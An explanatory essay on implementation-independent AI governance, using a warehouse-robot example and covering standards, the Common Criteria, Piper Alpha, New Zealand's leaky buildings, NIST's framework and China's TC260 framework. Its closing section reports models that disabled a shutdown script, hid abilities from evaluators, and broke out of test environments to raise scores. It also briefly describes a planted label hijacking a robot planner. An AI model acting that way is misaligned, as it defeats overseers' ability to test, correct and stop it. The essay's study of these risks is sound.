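# Implementation-Independent Governance Frameworks for AI Safety and Security

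## What governance frameworks, standards and controls are

A governance framework for AI is an organised set of outcomes, roles, processes and evidence requirements for managing the risks of AI systems. An implementation-independent framework sets out what an organisation must achieve and what evidence must show that it has done so, but lets whoever builds the system choose the product, model and technique. An implementation-specific standard prescribes the design, technique, component or test procedure for a given kind of product.

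The subject is broad because "AI system" is a broad term. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses it for any engineered or machine-based system that works towards given objectives by producing "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This includes loan-scoring programs, chatbots and robots. NIST adds that the data behind a system can change over time, sometimes unexpectedly, and that risks also depend on who operates the system and in what social setting. A rule written for one technique would miss most of these systems and risks and would soon be out of date. Leaving the technique out makes the rule last longer, but somebody then has to work out whether a particular system meets it.

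### A warehouse robot

In an invented example, a wheeled robot with a lifting arm moves crates around a warehouse where people also work. Its task planner turns an order such as "empty aisle 7 before the two o'clock lorry" into a sequence of moves. The planner is a general-purpose AI model that another company trained without warehouses particularly in mind. The planner sends these moves to an ordinary motion controller, which drives the wheels and the arm.

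The developer trained the model and sells access to it. The integrator bought access, built the robot around the model and sells the robot. The operator is the logistics company that runs the warehouse. The supervisor works for the operator, watches the robots during a shift and can stop them. The regulator is the public authority that can inspect the robot or the workplace and order the robot out of use.

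The robot poses five kinds of risk, which different parties have to address and which could all arise in a single incident. The technical risk is that an update to the developer's model makes the planner route the robot through an aisle it used to avoid. The organisational risk is that nobody at the operator has the job of retesting the robot after an update. The human risk is that the supervisor, having seen months of sensible plans, approves the next one without reading it. The regulatory risk is that the developer and integrator each believe the law makes the other responsible for assessing the planner, so neither has the documents when the regulator asks for them. The physical risk is that a heavy crate falls on someone or a wheel crushes a foot.

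### Governance, assurance, safety and security

People use "governance" on two scales. Within an organisation, it means the arrangements that direct the organisation, oversee it and hold it to account for its purpose, such as the operator's rule about who may restart a stopped robot. This is roughly the sense in *Defining good governance*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Across a society, governance includes "laws, regulations, policies, institutions, and norms", according to a UK government definition that appears in *AI assurance*, a guide by the law firm Burges Salmon. A statute on machinery is an example.

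Assurance, a term from accountancy, means both justified confidence that a stated claim about a system or organisation is true and the work that produces that confidence. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* emphasises the work, which it describes as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, product or organisation. A NIST glossary emphasises the result, "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. Both senses require a claim that is specific enough to test. For example, a tester can check the claim that "the robot stops before it touches a person standing in its path", whereas "the robot is safe" is too vague to test.

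An assurance case sets out such a claim together with the argument and evidence that support it. This structure is at the centre of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025). When the claim concerns safety, engineers call the case a safety case. The integrator could write one about its own robot, or pay somebody else to examine it. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, an essay on governing the most capable AI systems, Miles Brundage expects claims that are mistaken, fraudulent or too vague to check to do more damage as AI improves, so he wants evidence that even a hostile reader would accept.

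Safety has a more technical meaning than the everyday one. In ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, it is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Three further definitions sit under that phrase:

- Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.
- Risk is the combination of how probable the harm is and how severe it would be.
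- Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, on the current values of society.

A safe robot can therefore still hurt somebody, because some risk always remains. The tolerable level of risk can shift when better protection becomes affordable. The guide advises drafters to avoid the word "safe" where they can and name the objective instead, such as a "slip resistant" floor covering rather than a "safe" one. Its definition of harm is also narrower than is usual in AI policy. It covers injury and physical damage, which an unfair hiring model doesn't cause, whereas NIST includes fairness and privacy among the characteristics of trustworthy AI.

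Security is protection against deliberate attack or misuse. If someone sticks a printed label on a crate and the robot's planner treats the text as an order to drive into the loading bay, the result is the same crushed foot as before. A security failure can therefore also be a safety failure, but it requires different reasoning. *The Notion of Security Risk*, a chapter on security standards, argues that security risk should not be calculated from probability and severity, as safety risk is, because probability has no proper place in it. Its example is software with a vulnerability that lets the system enter a state from which harm inevitably follows. A brake wears out at a rate an engineer can measure, but a software flaw may do nothing for years until someone finds it and decides to use it, and then it may work every time. Many security teams estimate likelihoods anyway, and they need some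 way to decide what to fix first. The objection is strongest when they treat deliberate attacks like mechanical wear.

Safety engineers use the word "misuse" without implying malice. Under the ISO/IEC guide, designers should allow for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier never intended but that can be predicted from ordinary behaviour. A tired worker who rides on the robot is misusing it in that sense.

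### Five kinds of document

The integrator's compliance folder might hold a statute, a framework, a standard, a list of controls and a policy from the model's developer. These documents can look similar, but they differ in who wrote them and in what happens to a company that ignores them.

Legislatures write laws, and regulators often fill in the detail. A law binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it, and a company that breaks it may face a fine, a lawsuit or an order to take its product off the market. The leading example for AI is the European Union's AI Act, and Brundage notes that its penalties can run to a percentage of a company's income. *Technical Regulations and Standards under the WTO Agreement* explains that, in trade law, a technical regulation and a standard can both specify what a product must be like, but only compliance with a technical regulation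 is mandatory.

A framework organises the work of managing risk and usually leaves the details to its users. Public agencies write many of them. The best-known for AI is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which the agency released in January 2023 after three workshops and public comment on two drafts. NIST intended it to be voluntary and to suit any sector or use. A company that ignores it breaks no law, but may have trouble explaining to a customer or a court what it did instead. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

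President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 requiring US agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" outside statutes, on the ground that the new term better describes what the technology can do (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The order relies on the definition of AI already in US law, according to the law firm Wiley (2026, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*), so the new term covers the same systems and implies no superhuman ability. NIST (2026) therefore used the new term in the title of its SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the draft it put out for comment on 9 December to succeed its 2023 framework.

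Committees of volunteers and delegates at standards bodies write most standards. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are federations of national bodies, which vote on what to publish. A guide such as ISO/IEC's on safety needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote. IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes some standards jointly with them, develops standards by consensus among volunteers and warns that it does not independently test or verify their contents. The authority of a standard therefore rests largely on agreement among the experts who took part. Compliance is voluntary, according to the US International Trade Administration. The obvious example for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard that covers how an organisation sets policy, assigns duties, checks results and improves. A company that does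 not meet it may be refused a certificate or lose the one it has.

Writers on AI also use "standard" more loosely. Brundage uses it for any detailed, shared account of what counts as "safe and secure enough", whether or not a standards body has codified it. He points out that a formal technical standard can sit behind a paywall, read by hardly anyone, while an informal norm may shape what companies do every day.

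A control is a technical or organisational measure that reduces a risk, such as an emergency stop button or a training course for supervisors. Government agencies and industry associations compile catalogues of controls, from which an organisation can choose those that fit its risks. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published one such catalogue, the AI Controls Matrix, in 2025. An organisation need not adopt every control in a catalogue, but it does have to justify omissions, usually to an auditor or a customer, by showing that the risk does not arise or that another measure deals with it.

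Lastly, a company can write rules for itself. Anthropic, an AI developer, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy sets out the safeguards the company means to apply as its models become more capable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is also a company policy, despite its title. Such a policy binds staff because their managers enforce it, but the company can rewrite it. A company that breaks its policy damages its reputation and may face a legal claim if it misled customers about what it was doing. Companies also make promises jointly. Technology firms signed an accord alongside the September order (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), and Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, describes the result as a voluntary framework for self-regulation.

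A voluntary document can become binding on a particular company. If the operator's purchase contract requires the integrator to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, losing it breaches the contract. An insurer might charge the integrator more if it has no certificate, and an investor might ask about it before lending. Brundage counts procurement rules, insurance criteria and investors' checks among the pressures that could make AI developers follow safety standards, and he would like several to operate at once. A legislature can go further and refer to a standard in law.

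### One requirement, written two ways

Who wrote a document and whether it binds are separate matters from how its requirements are worded. A law can prescribe the exact height of a guard rail, and a company policy can demand a result and nothing more. Suppose the operator wants its workers protected from collisions with the robot. It could ask for an outcome:

> The robot must not strike a person hard enough to cause injury, whatever move the planner requests. The integrator must hold evidence that the robot meets this requirement in the conditions of the operator's warehouse.

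Or it could prescribe a design (the figures are invented):

> The robot must carry a laser scanner 20 centimetres above the floor. The scanner must cut power to the wheels within half a second of detecting an object less than 1.5 metres ahead.

An inspector with a tape measure and a stopwatch can check the second version in a morning, and the integrator knows what to buy. But the scanner sweeps a flat plane near the floor, so it may miss a worker who leans into the aisle from a raised platform, and the robot could hit that worker while meeting the requirement. Under the first version, that collision would count as a failure if it caused an injury. The integrator could also use cameras, a very low speed with soft bumpers, or a fence that keeps people out. However, somebody would have to decide which conditions matter, how hard an impact is acceptable, and how much testing is enough.

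The two wordings also differ in who assesses the risk, which ISO/IEC tell committees to settle early. A committee writing for a specific product can assess the known hazards itself and give manufacturers the solution, or it can leave manufacturers to identify and assess the hazards. The laser scanner is a solution to a hazard that someone had already identified. Article 2.8 of the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* commits member governments to base technical regulations on performance rather than design, but only "wherever appropriate".

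Neither version mentions the AI model. If the developer replaces it, the tape measure will give the same reading, but under the outcome wording the integrator has to review its evidence again. Trials with the old planner may now be weak evidence, while brakes and sensors that override any planner might need no new tests.

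## What makes a requirement independent of implementation

The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, gives a formal account of implementation independence. It is also published as ISO/IEC 15408. A group of governments that recognise one another's security certificates maintains the standard, and vendors of firewalls, smart cards and operating systems pay laboratories to evaluate their products against it.

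The standard has two main kinds of document. A Protection Profile is an "implementation-independent statement of security needs" for a type of product. A Security Target is an "implementation-dependent statement of security requirements" for one product. A group of buyers might write a Protection Profile for firewalls, and each vendor would then write a Security Target for its own product.

### From Protection Profile to Security Target

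Both documents usually begin with a security problem, made up of threats, policies and assumptions. A threat is a harmful action that somebody or something could take against an asset, such as a paid, expert hacker copying confidential files from a company network. A policy is a security rule that an organisation or a legislature imposes, such as a national standard for passwords. An assumption is about the product's surroundings, for example that users will not write down their passwords.

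The security objectives come next. They describe a solution in ordinary language and divide the work between the product and its surroundings. The author must trace each objective to the security problem and justify the link. The requirements follow, in a standardised vocabulary that makes products easier to compare. Functional requirements cover what the product must do. Assurance requirements cover what the developer and the evaluator must do to show that it works, such as testing it or examining its design. Authors often take assurance requirements from ready-made packages called evaluation assurance levels.

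Suppose that several logistics companies write a Protection Profile for warehouse robots, and that the integrator from the earlier example writes a Security Target for its own model. Simplified, and in plainer words than the standard allows, the two might look like this:

| Part | Protection Profile | Security Target |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Any mobile robot that takes orders over a network | One model of robot, with its software version and manual |
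| Threat | An outsider sends the robot false orders | The same, plus an outsider who alters the robot's map |
| Assumption | The operator keeps strangers out of the warehouse | The same |
| Objective for the product | The robot obeys only authorised senders | The same, plus an objective to protect the map |
| Objective for the surroundings | The operator cancels the access of staff who leave | The same |
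| Functional requirement | The robot verifies the origin of each order before moving | The robot verifies a digital signature on each order, using a named algorithm |
| Assurance requirement | A laboratory tests the check and looks for ways round it | The same, for this model |
| Summary of the design | None | A chip in the motion controller holds the keys and rejects unsigned orders |

The integrator gets from the first document to the second in four steps:

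1. It states which Protection Profile its robot conforms to.
2. It carries over the profile's problem, objectives and requirements, and may add its own.
3. It makes the choices that the profile left open, for instance by selecting an item from a list or adding detail to a requirement.
4. It describes how the robot meets each functional requirement.

An evaluator can then check the Security Target against the profile and the robot against the Security Target.

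The integrator's freedom depends on the type of conformance that the profile requires. Under "strict" conformance, the Security Target must contain everything in the profile but can contain more. Under "exact" conformance, which the 2022 edition made a formal part of the standard, the evaluation must not go beyond the profile. "Demonstrable" conformance is looser and lets a vendor word its requirements differently if it can show that they solve the same problem at least as well. The Common Criteria recommend strict conformance for requirements "that are to be adhered to in a single manner", so an implementation-independent document can still leave a designer very little freedom.

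An evaluation supports only the conclusion that the product and its surroundings together counter the listed threats if the product meets its functional requirements and the surroundings meet their objectives. The laboratory tests the product but assumes the surroundings meet their objectives. An operator that wants to know whether its administrators are honest or its doors lock has to find out another way. The standard also takes the security problem as given and has no method for deriving it, so the robot could pass and still be compromised by an attack that wasn't listed.

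ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), which replaced the 2022 edition in May, warns about this freedom. Combining the standard with unsuitable test methods or irrelevant security properties can produce "meaningless evaluation results". ISO/IEC therefore advise buyers to check which properties the laboratory evaluated, and how, before relying on a certificate.

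### Independent of what?

The Common Criteria allow authors to write add-on modules for particular technologies. One module might cover Bluetooth and another wireless networking, and an author can combine either with a profile for operating systems or for mobile devices. The standard classes these modules as implementation-independent too, even though each is tied to a particular technique. Any manufacturer's Bluetooth chip could meet the Bluetooth module, but a device that communicates by some other means could not.

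"Technology-neutral" and similar labels blur this difference, and there are at least four kinds of independence worth separating:

- **Technique.** The requirement does not depend on how the system works. "The robot must not injure anyone" applies whether a neural network or a hand-written program plans the route.
- **Product or organisation.** Anyone's product, or any company, could meet it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy could avoid naming any technique and would still be a policy for one company.
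- **Sector.** It makes sense in a hospital as well as in a warehouse. NIST designed its AI framework this way, whereas a limit on bacteria in meat has no use in a bank.
- **Jurisdiction.** It does not rely on one country's law or institutions. Organisations anywhere can use ISO/IEC 42001, but the EU's AI Act covers many techniques and sectors and has force only within the reach of EU law.

### Rules about designs, results and management

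One of the earlier robot requirements specified a design and the other an outcome. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, add a third type, which requires planning. They divide a company's activity into planning, acting and producing outputs, and classify regulation by the stage at which it intervenes. Technology-based rules, the design-based kind, specify equipment or actions, performance-based rules specify a result, and management-based rules require a company to plan for a public goal but let it choose the means.

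Food safety shows why a regulator might want the third kind. US meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff" that is poor at detecting microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry companies to use a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. A company lists the hazards at each stage of processing and finds the points where it can control them. It then sets a limit for each point, monitors it, corrects any breach and keeps records. The department does not approve a company's plan in advance, but can find the company in violation if the plan is inadequate or contaminated meat leaves the plant.

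Some management-based laws demand less. Massachusetts required heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less of them, and a state-authorised planner had to certify each plan, but companies did not have to carry out their plans. Such a law lets engineers choose the technique and does not require a particular result, but it still prescribes in detail how managers must plan. They have to do the analysis, write the document and find an authorised planner.

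According to Coglianese and Lazer, performance rules suit cases where the government can cheaply measure the result, or something that tracks it closely. Design rules suit industries where companies are much alike and their technology is stable, because the government can find a good design and require everyone to use it. Management-based rules have the strongest case where results are hard to measure and companies differ or change quickly. Much of AI seems to fall in this last group, although a robot's stopping distance is easy to measure and many warehouse robots have similar brakes.

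Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards, using "standard" in a different sense from ISO's. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) bases the distinction on when a legal command's content is decided. "Drive no faster than 100 kilometres an hour" is a rule because its content is fixed before anyone drives, while "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Rules usually cost more to write than standards but less to interpret, both for the people who must obey them and for whoever judges them. A precise rule is therefore worth the cost of writing when thousands of people will face the same question, but less so when the question comes up once.

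Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards is separate from the others. A limit in newtons on how hard a robot may hit someone is a rule in this sense, yet it leaves the design open. "Fit suitable sensors" is a standard, yet it requires the designer to use sensors. An exact requirement can therefore be independent of implementation, and vague wording does not guarantee independence.

### A substitution test

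One can test whether a requirement is independent of technique by substituting another technique that could do the same job, then asking whether the requirement still makes sense and whether an assessor could still check it. The earlier rule about the laser scanner fails this test if the robot uses cameras, but the ban on injurious collisions passes. Some requirements in AI policy are harder to classify.

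**The EU's compute threshold.** The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. The developer then has extra duties unless it can rebut the presumption. The threshold still works if developers switch from one type of neural network to another. But if a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, or gets better answers by letting the model compute for longer after training, the regulator can still count the training operations, but the count is a worse guide to what the model can do. A hand-written program would have a count of zero, however capable it was.

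Coglianese and Lazer accept measures of this kind when they track the result well. A regulator can calculate a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, without measuring them directly, because chemistry fixes the relation between the two. The relation between training compute and capability changes as methods improve, so the threshold is only partly independent of implementation and will need revision. This does less harm when the threshold is used to select models for closer examination than it would if the threshold defined which models are dangerous. The Act also lets the European Commission designate models below the threshold.

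A duty to keep readable reasoning logs fails the test because it depends on how a model reasons. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a rule could require developers to keep that text for investigators. A model that does the same work inside its network would have no such text to keep. The rule could instead require that, after an incident, an investigator be able to establish what information the system acted on and why it did what it did. This version makes sense for any technique, but for some techniques nobody may know how to check it. A legislature might also prefer the original wording because it discourages models that reason without leaving a readable record. A requirement that fails the test favours a technique, but it may still be justified.

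A duty to ensure that a person can stop the system makes sense for a robot, a chatbot or a loan-scoring program, so it passes the first part of the test. It is harder to check. Cutting the power to a robot mid-lift might make it drop the crate, and a button that stops one copy of a program does not stop copies on other computers. The assessor needs to know how quickly the system must stop and what state it must be in afterwards. Those details differ between types of system, and the duty is hard to enforce until someone supplies them.

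### Piper Alpha and the case against prescription

Whether a requirement is independent of implementation is a separate question from whether it should be. Two failures outside AI, one on an oil platform and one in housing, are relevant to the second question.

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil production platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 men. Workers had restarted a pump without knowing that the previous shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance, and flammable liquid leaked out and ignited. *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) reports that Britain then regulated offshore safety mainly through uniform, rigid rules that inspectors enforced on every installation. Rules about equipment do little to prevent failures caused by one shift not knowing what another has done.

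Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led a public inquiry and made 106 recommendations. He found that many of the rules were too restrictive because they imposed particular solutions, and that they had fallen behind the technology (Vielvoye, 1990). He wanted regulations to set goals instead, but he did not want to abolish prescriptive rules. The energy secretary acknowledged to Parliament that some detailed rules would still be necessary (Hansard, 1990).

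Under the new system, an operator had to identify the hazards on its own platform and show, in a safety case, that it had reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable. The regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to an evaluation by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Barrell (1992), writing as head of HSE's new Offshore Safety Division, describes the preparations in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*. Onshore chemical plants only had to give the regulator certain information, but offshore operators bore the burden of proof and needed the regulator to accept their safety cases.

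Giving operators this freedom required a larger regulator. The division started in April 1991 with about 100 staff. A year later it had 226, including 108 inspectors, and it aimed for about 400 by April 1994. The government planned to raise spending from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95.

Some companies complained that HSE's draft guidance on temporary refuges, where workers shelter until they can leave a burning platform, was too prescriptive. Barrell agreed that an operator should choose a refuge suited to its own installation, since a small unmanned platform is very different from Piper Alpha. But he rejected the conclusion that there should be no minimum standards and that everything should be negotiable.

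Charles Woolfson argued in *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy* that the industry had won too much in that negotiation. He said companies dismissed any regulation with specific targets as "old-fashioned" and "prescriptive", and used the language of modern goal-setting to keep wide discretion for themselves. If he is right, a demand for implementation independence can simply be a demand for less regulation, and readers can't tell from the wording alone whether it is.

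Piper Alpha is good evidence that a platform can be badly managed under detailed rules, but weaker evidence that goal-setting is safer, because Britain made other changes at the same time. It moved responsibility from the Departments of Energy and Transport to a single safety regulator, hired inspectors and gave workers' safety representatives legal protection against dismissal. Any later improvement could be due as much to those changes as to the new style of rule. The example was still influential. Paterson recounts in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* that, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, there were calls for the United States to replace its prescriptive offshore rules with something closer to the British system.

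### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's builders had complaints much like Cullen's. In the 1980s, 19 government departments administered building provisions from more than 30 Acts, and local councils added their own bylaws. The Building Act 1991 replaced most of this with a national code, which took effect in January 1993. The code specified how a building must perform and let the owner choose the materials and methods.

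An owner could show compliance by following an Approved Document, which contained worked solutions or methods of verification that councils had to accept. The owner could instead propose an "alternative solution", which a council or a private certifier could approve if it was "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that the building would meet the code.

Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* describes the flaws in a Mediterranean style of house that became popular in New Zealand from the mid-1990s. The houses had no eaves to keep rain off the walls. A continuous skin of plaster or fibre cement covered a timber frame, often with no cavity behind it to drain water, and from 1995 the timber was often untreated. New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and its heavy rain often comes with wind that drives water into cracks. Water got in, could not get out, and rotted the frames. In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers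 estimated that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes had the problem. On a consensus figure of 42,000, repairs and related costs came to 11.3 billion New Zealand dollars.

The official investigation by Hunn, Bond and Kernohan (2002), *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings*, found faults in both the code and how people applied it. The clause on external moisture aimed to protect people from illness and injury, not to keep the building itself sound. Its Approved Document was "exceedingly light on detail", and so was the one on durability. Most other parts of the code had measurable criteria, but for these two the test of reasonable grounds was subjective. Councils and certifiers often relied on product appraisals and producers' own statements without further scrutiny. Some developers wound up their companies after finishing a project, which left owners with nobody to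 sue.

In the substitution test's terms, builders had substituted untreated timber for treated timber and sealant for eaves. The requirement to keep water out still made sense, but officials could no longer tell from a plan whether a house would meet it.

Defenders of the code say the required outcome was right and the builders broke the law. The trade magazine Building Today insists that "Not one leaky building complied with the New Zealand Building Code." Yet owners told Hunn and colleagues of nearly new homes that leaked despite having official certificates of compliance. A required outcome gives a buyer little protection if the official who certifies the house cannot recognise a failure until it leaks.

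*Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* attributes part of the problem to weak feedback. Local authorities ran the system separately, so they were slow to learn from failures elsewhere. The paper also argues that the reformers treated uncertainty as known risk. They expected insurers and courts to put a price on bad building, which is difficult when nobody yet knows how a new kind of wall fails.

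The repair bill does not measure the cost of choosing performance-based rules. Layton points out that a fair comparison would estimate what would have happened under the old regime and count the benefits of cheaper and more inventive building. Adjusting for inflation alone reduces the bill to 5.6 billion dollars in 1991 prices. Layton thinks it conceivable that the reform did more good than harm. Most of the people Hunn and colleagues interviewed did not want the old rules back, and the investigators judged the Act "fundamentally sound". New Zealand replaced the regime in 2004 with a more conservative one that was still performance-based, according to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*.

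### The argument for independence

The usual argument for implementation-independent requirements has four premises:

1. Techniques change faster than rules.
2. Rule-makers can state outcomes without naming the means.
3. Developers know the means best.
4. Somebody can verify the outcomes.

If all four premises are true, rule-makers should specify outcomes and let developers choose how to reach them. Each is open to objection, and the fourth is the most doubtful.

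**Techniques change faster than rules.** Cullen's complaint about outdated offshore rules supports this, and AI models change much faster than oil platforms. But parts of an AI system hardly change. A falling crate behaves as it did fifty years ago, so a rule about brakes may outlast several generations of planning software. A framework can therefore prescribe the stable parts and leave the rest open, which fits Coglianese and Lazer's view that technology-based rules suit stable technology.

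New Zealand's experience suggests a more awkward objection, that rapid change also makes outcomes harder to judge because a new technique may fail in ways for which no test exists. Supporters of independence can answer that officials should demand stronger evidence for unfamiliar methods. That is sensible, but it gives up some of the speed that made independence attractive.

**Rule-makers can state outcomes without naming the means.** They often can for physical injury, though they may leave out something they take for granted, as New Zealand's moisture clause left out the survival of the house. Other outcomes are in dispute. A bank could define fair lending as equal approval rates or equal error rates across groups, and often it cannot achieve both. The best response is for the rule-maker to choose a measure and publish it, which makes the requirement more precise without tying the bank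 to a particular model. That choice is political, and if the rule-maker avoids it, the developer will make it instead.

**Developers know the means best.** Coglianese and Lazer assume for the sake of analysis that companies can generally work out how to achieve a public goal more easily than government can. They add that companies may have no motive to spend money on the goal or to reveal what they know. The knowledge may also be split between companies. The warehouse integrator understands its robot's brakes but did not train the planner, and the planner's developer may never have seen the warehouse. Britain required offshore operators to prove their safety case to a regulator that could refuse it. This gives a company a reason to share its knowledge, provided the regulator's staff can tell a good case from a poor one.

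**Somebody can verify the outcomes.** Performance-based rules lose much of their advantage when results are hard or expensive to measure. The risk of rare disasters is hard to measure because a platform that has not exploded for ten years may be safe or may have been lucky. In *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, May (2007) studied building and fire safety, food safety and nuclear plants, and found gaps in accountability where regulators had moved from prescribing actions to regulating systems or results. Such gaps can also allow subtle forms of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

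One partial remedy is for the regulator to ask for a reasoned demonstration instead of waiting for results, as Britain did offshore. Another is to require a management process, as in meat plants. A regulator can also publish a detailed solution that companies may choose to follow, as New Zealand did with its Approved Documents. Harmonised standards play roughly the same role in EU law. An optional solution gives small companies clear instructions and inspectors something definite to check, but it has to be good, and New Zealand's solutions for keeping out rain and ensuring durability were inadequate.

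Where none of these remedies is available, prescribing a design may be better, even though the design will become outdated. The reasoning log may be one such case. It favours one way of building models and could become useless if developers abandon that approach, but until then it would give investigators something to read, which the outcome-based version does not guarantee.

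## How the frameworks are built and divided

A requirement such as "the robot must not injure anyone" achieves little until somebody decides which robots it covers, who must meet it and what would prove compliance. Governance frameworks set out these decisions in one place, and most contain some version of the same eight parts.

| Part | What it settles | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
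| Scope | Which systems, uses and organisations the framework covers | A bank calls its lending model "statistics" and exempts it |
| Principles | What matters most when requirements conflict or run out | Staff who meet a new situation have nothing to reason from |
| Risk taxonomy | Which kinds of harm to look for | Each team looks only for the harms it already knows |
| Outcomes | What must be true when the work is finished | People hold meetings and write documents but can never fail |
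| Roles | Who does each task | The developer and the integrator each leave testing to the other |
| Risk tiers | How much effort each system deserves | A spam filter gets the same review as a surgical robot |
| Evidence | What would show that an outcome has been reached | The company's word settles the matter |
| Review | When to look again | An approval survives a model update that should have ended it |

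Most of these parts appear in a framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. The OCC (2026) wrote it for the examiners who assess how banks use AI in lending, payments, fraud detection and other everyday business. Its 16 components start with each system's purpose and permitted use and include accountability, testing, documentation, monitoring and internal audit. A separate chapter sorts systems into risk tiers.

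The parts depend on one another. If a framework has tiers but does not require evidence, a company can put its own system in the lowest tier and do nothing more. A taxonomy lists risks, but nobody is responsible for addressing them unless the framework also assigns roles.

### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

Version 1.0 of NIST's framework has two parts. The first explains how to think about AI risk and describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST expects a trustworthy system to work accurately and dependably, avoid endangering people, withstand attacks and recover from failures, protect privacy, and treat people fairly. People should also be able to understand why it produced a given output and find out who is responsible for the system. The second part, called the Core, contains four functions, divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an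 outcome in a sentence or two.

| Function | Categories | Subcategories | What the categories cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 | Policies; accountability and training; workforce diversity; a culture that takes risk seriously; engagement with outsiders; suppliers |
| Map | 5 | 18 | The system's purpose and setting; the type of system; its capabilities, benefits and costs; risks from its components; effects on people |
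| Measure | 4 | 22 | Choice of metrics; tests against the seven characteristics; tracking of risks over time; checks on whether the measurements work |
| Manage | 4 | 13 | Ranking of risks and responses; plans to increase benefits and reduce harm; suppliers; recovery and communication |

Govern applies across the whole organisation at every stage. The other three functions can apply to one system at a time.

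The subcategory numbered Manage 2.4 deals with switching systems off. An organisation should have a working means to override, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose performance does not match its intended use, and the people responsible should know that it is their job. The operator of the warehouse robots could put this into practice in five steps:

1. It looks up the robot's intended use, which it should have recorded under another subcategory, Map 1.1. If it has no such record, nobody can say when the robot has departed from it.
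2. It chooses a trigger, such as two routes through a closed aisle in one shift.
3. It assigns the decisions. The supervisor can stop a robot without asking anyone, but only the shift manager can restart it.
4. It has the integrator build a stop that lowers the crate before cutting the power, and a manual mode so that lorries still leave on time.
5. It rehearses the procedure and keeps the records.

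NIST also publishes a Playbook of optional suggestions for each subcategory. The suggestions for this one include preserving material for investigators and setting criteria for putting a system back into service.

The operator had to supply every number in that example. Another operator could tolerate ten bad routes a shift, take ten minutes to stop a robot, and also report that it had achieved Manage 2.4. NIST made the framework "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic", so each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate, and version 1.0 has no risk tiers that set stricter requirements for a robot than for a spelling checker. This makes it hard to compare two companies' claims to follow the framework unless both also publish their thresholds.

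NIST's diagram for the draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, has the same four functions, so companies that organised their work around them can probably keep that arrangement. The most visible change is the new name. The White House's 2025 instruction to remove references to diversity, misinformation and climate change could alter more of the content. In version 1.0, the instruction applies most directly to the third Govern category, which concerns diversity in the teams that manage AI risk, and it gives no reason to change Manage 2.4.

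Contracts, software tools and other frameworks cite NIST's subcategories by number. If NIST deletes even one category and renumbers the rest, those citations will point to the wrong requirement. Until version 2.0 is final, companies that want stable references have reason to keep citing version 1.0 and to name the version when they do.

### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

NIST organises its framework around what an organisation should achieve. China's equivalent starts from what can go wrong. TC260, the committee responsible for China's national cybersecurity standards, has published an edition every September since 2024, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into three classes:

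- **Inherent risks** come from the technology: its models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. Examples are false outputs, poisoned training data and flaws in chips.
- **Application risks** arise when people put the technology to use. They include the risks of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) and of physical AI, such as robots, which TC260 calls embodied AI.
- **Secondary risks** are wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, up to and including AI that escapes human control.

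The next chapter gives technical countermeasures under the same three headings, so readers can find the remedies for each class of hazard and see whether any class has none. A further chapter covers measures for government and industry, such as regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try new technology under supervision with some allowance for error. The last chapter has separate guidelines for people who develop models, build and deploy applications, run them, or use them.

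The classes overlap, however. In a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour, TC260 describes reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to raise their scores. It classes this behaviour as an inherent risk, but an agent that oversteps its permissions or launches a cyberattack in pursuit of a legitimate goal is also an application risk. A company that read only one chapter's countermeasures could miss some that apply to it.

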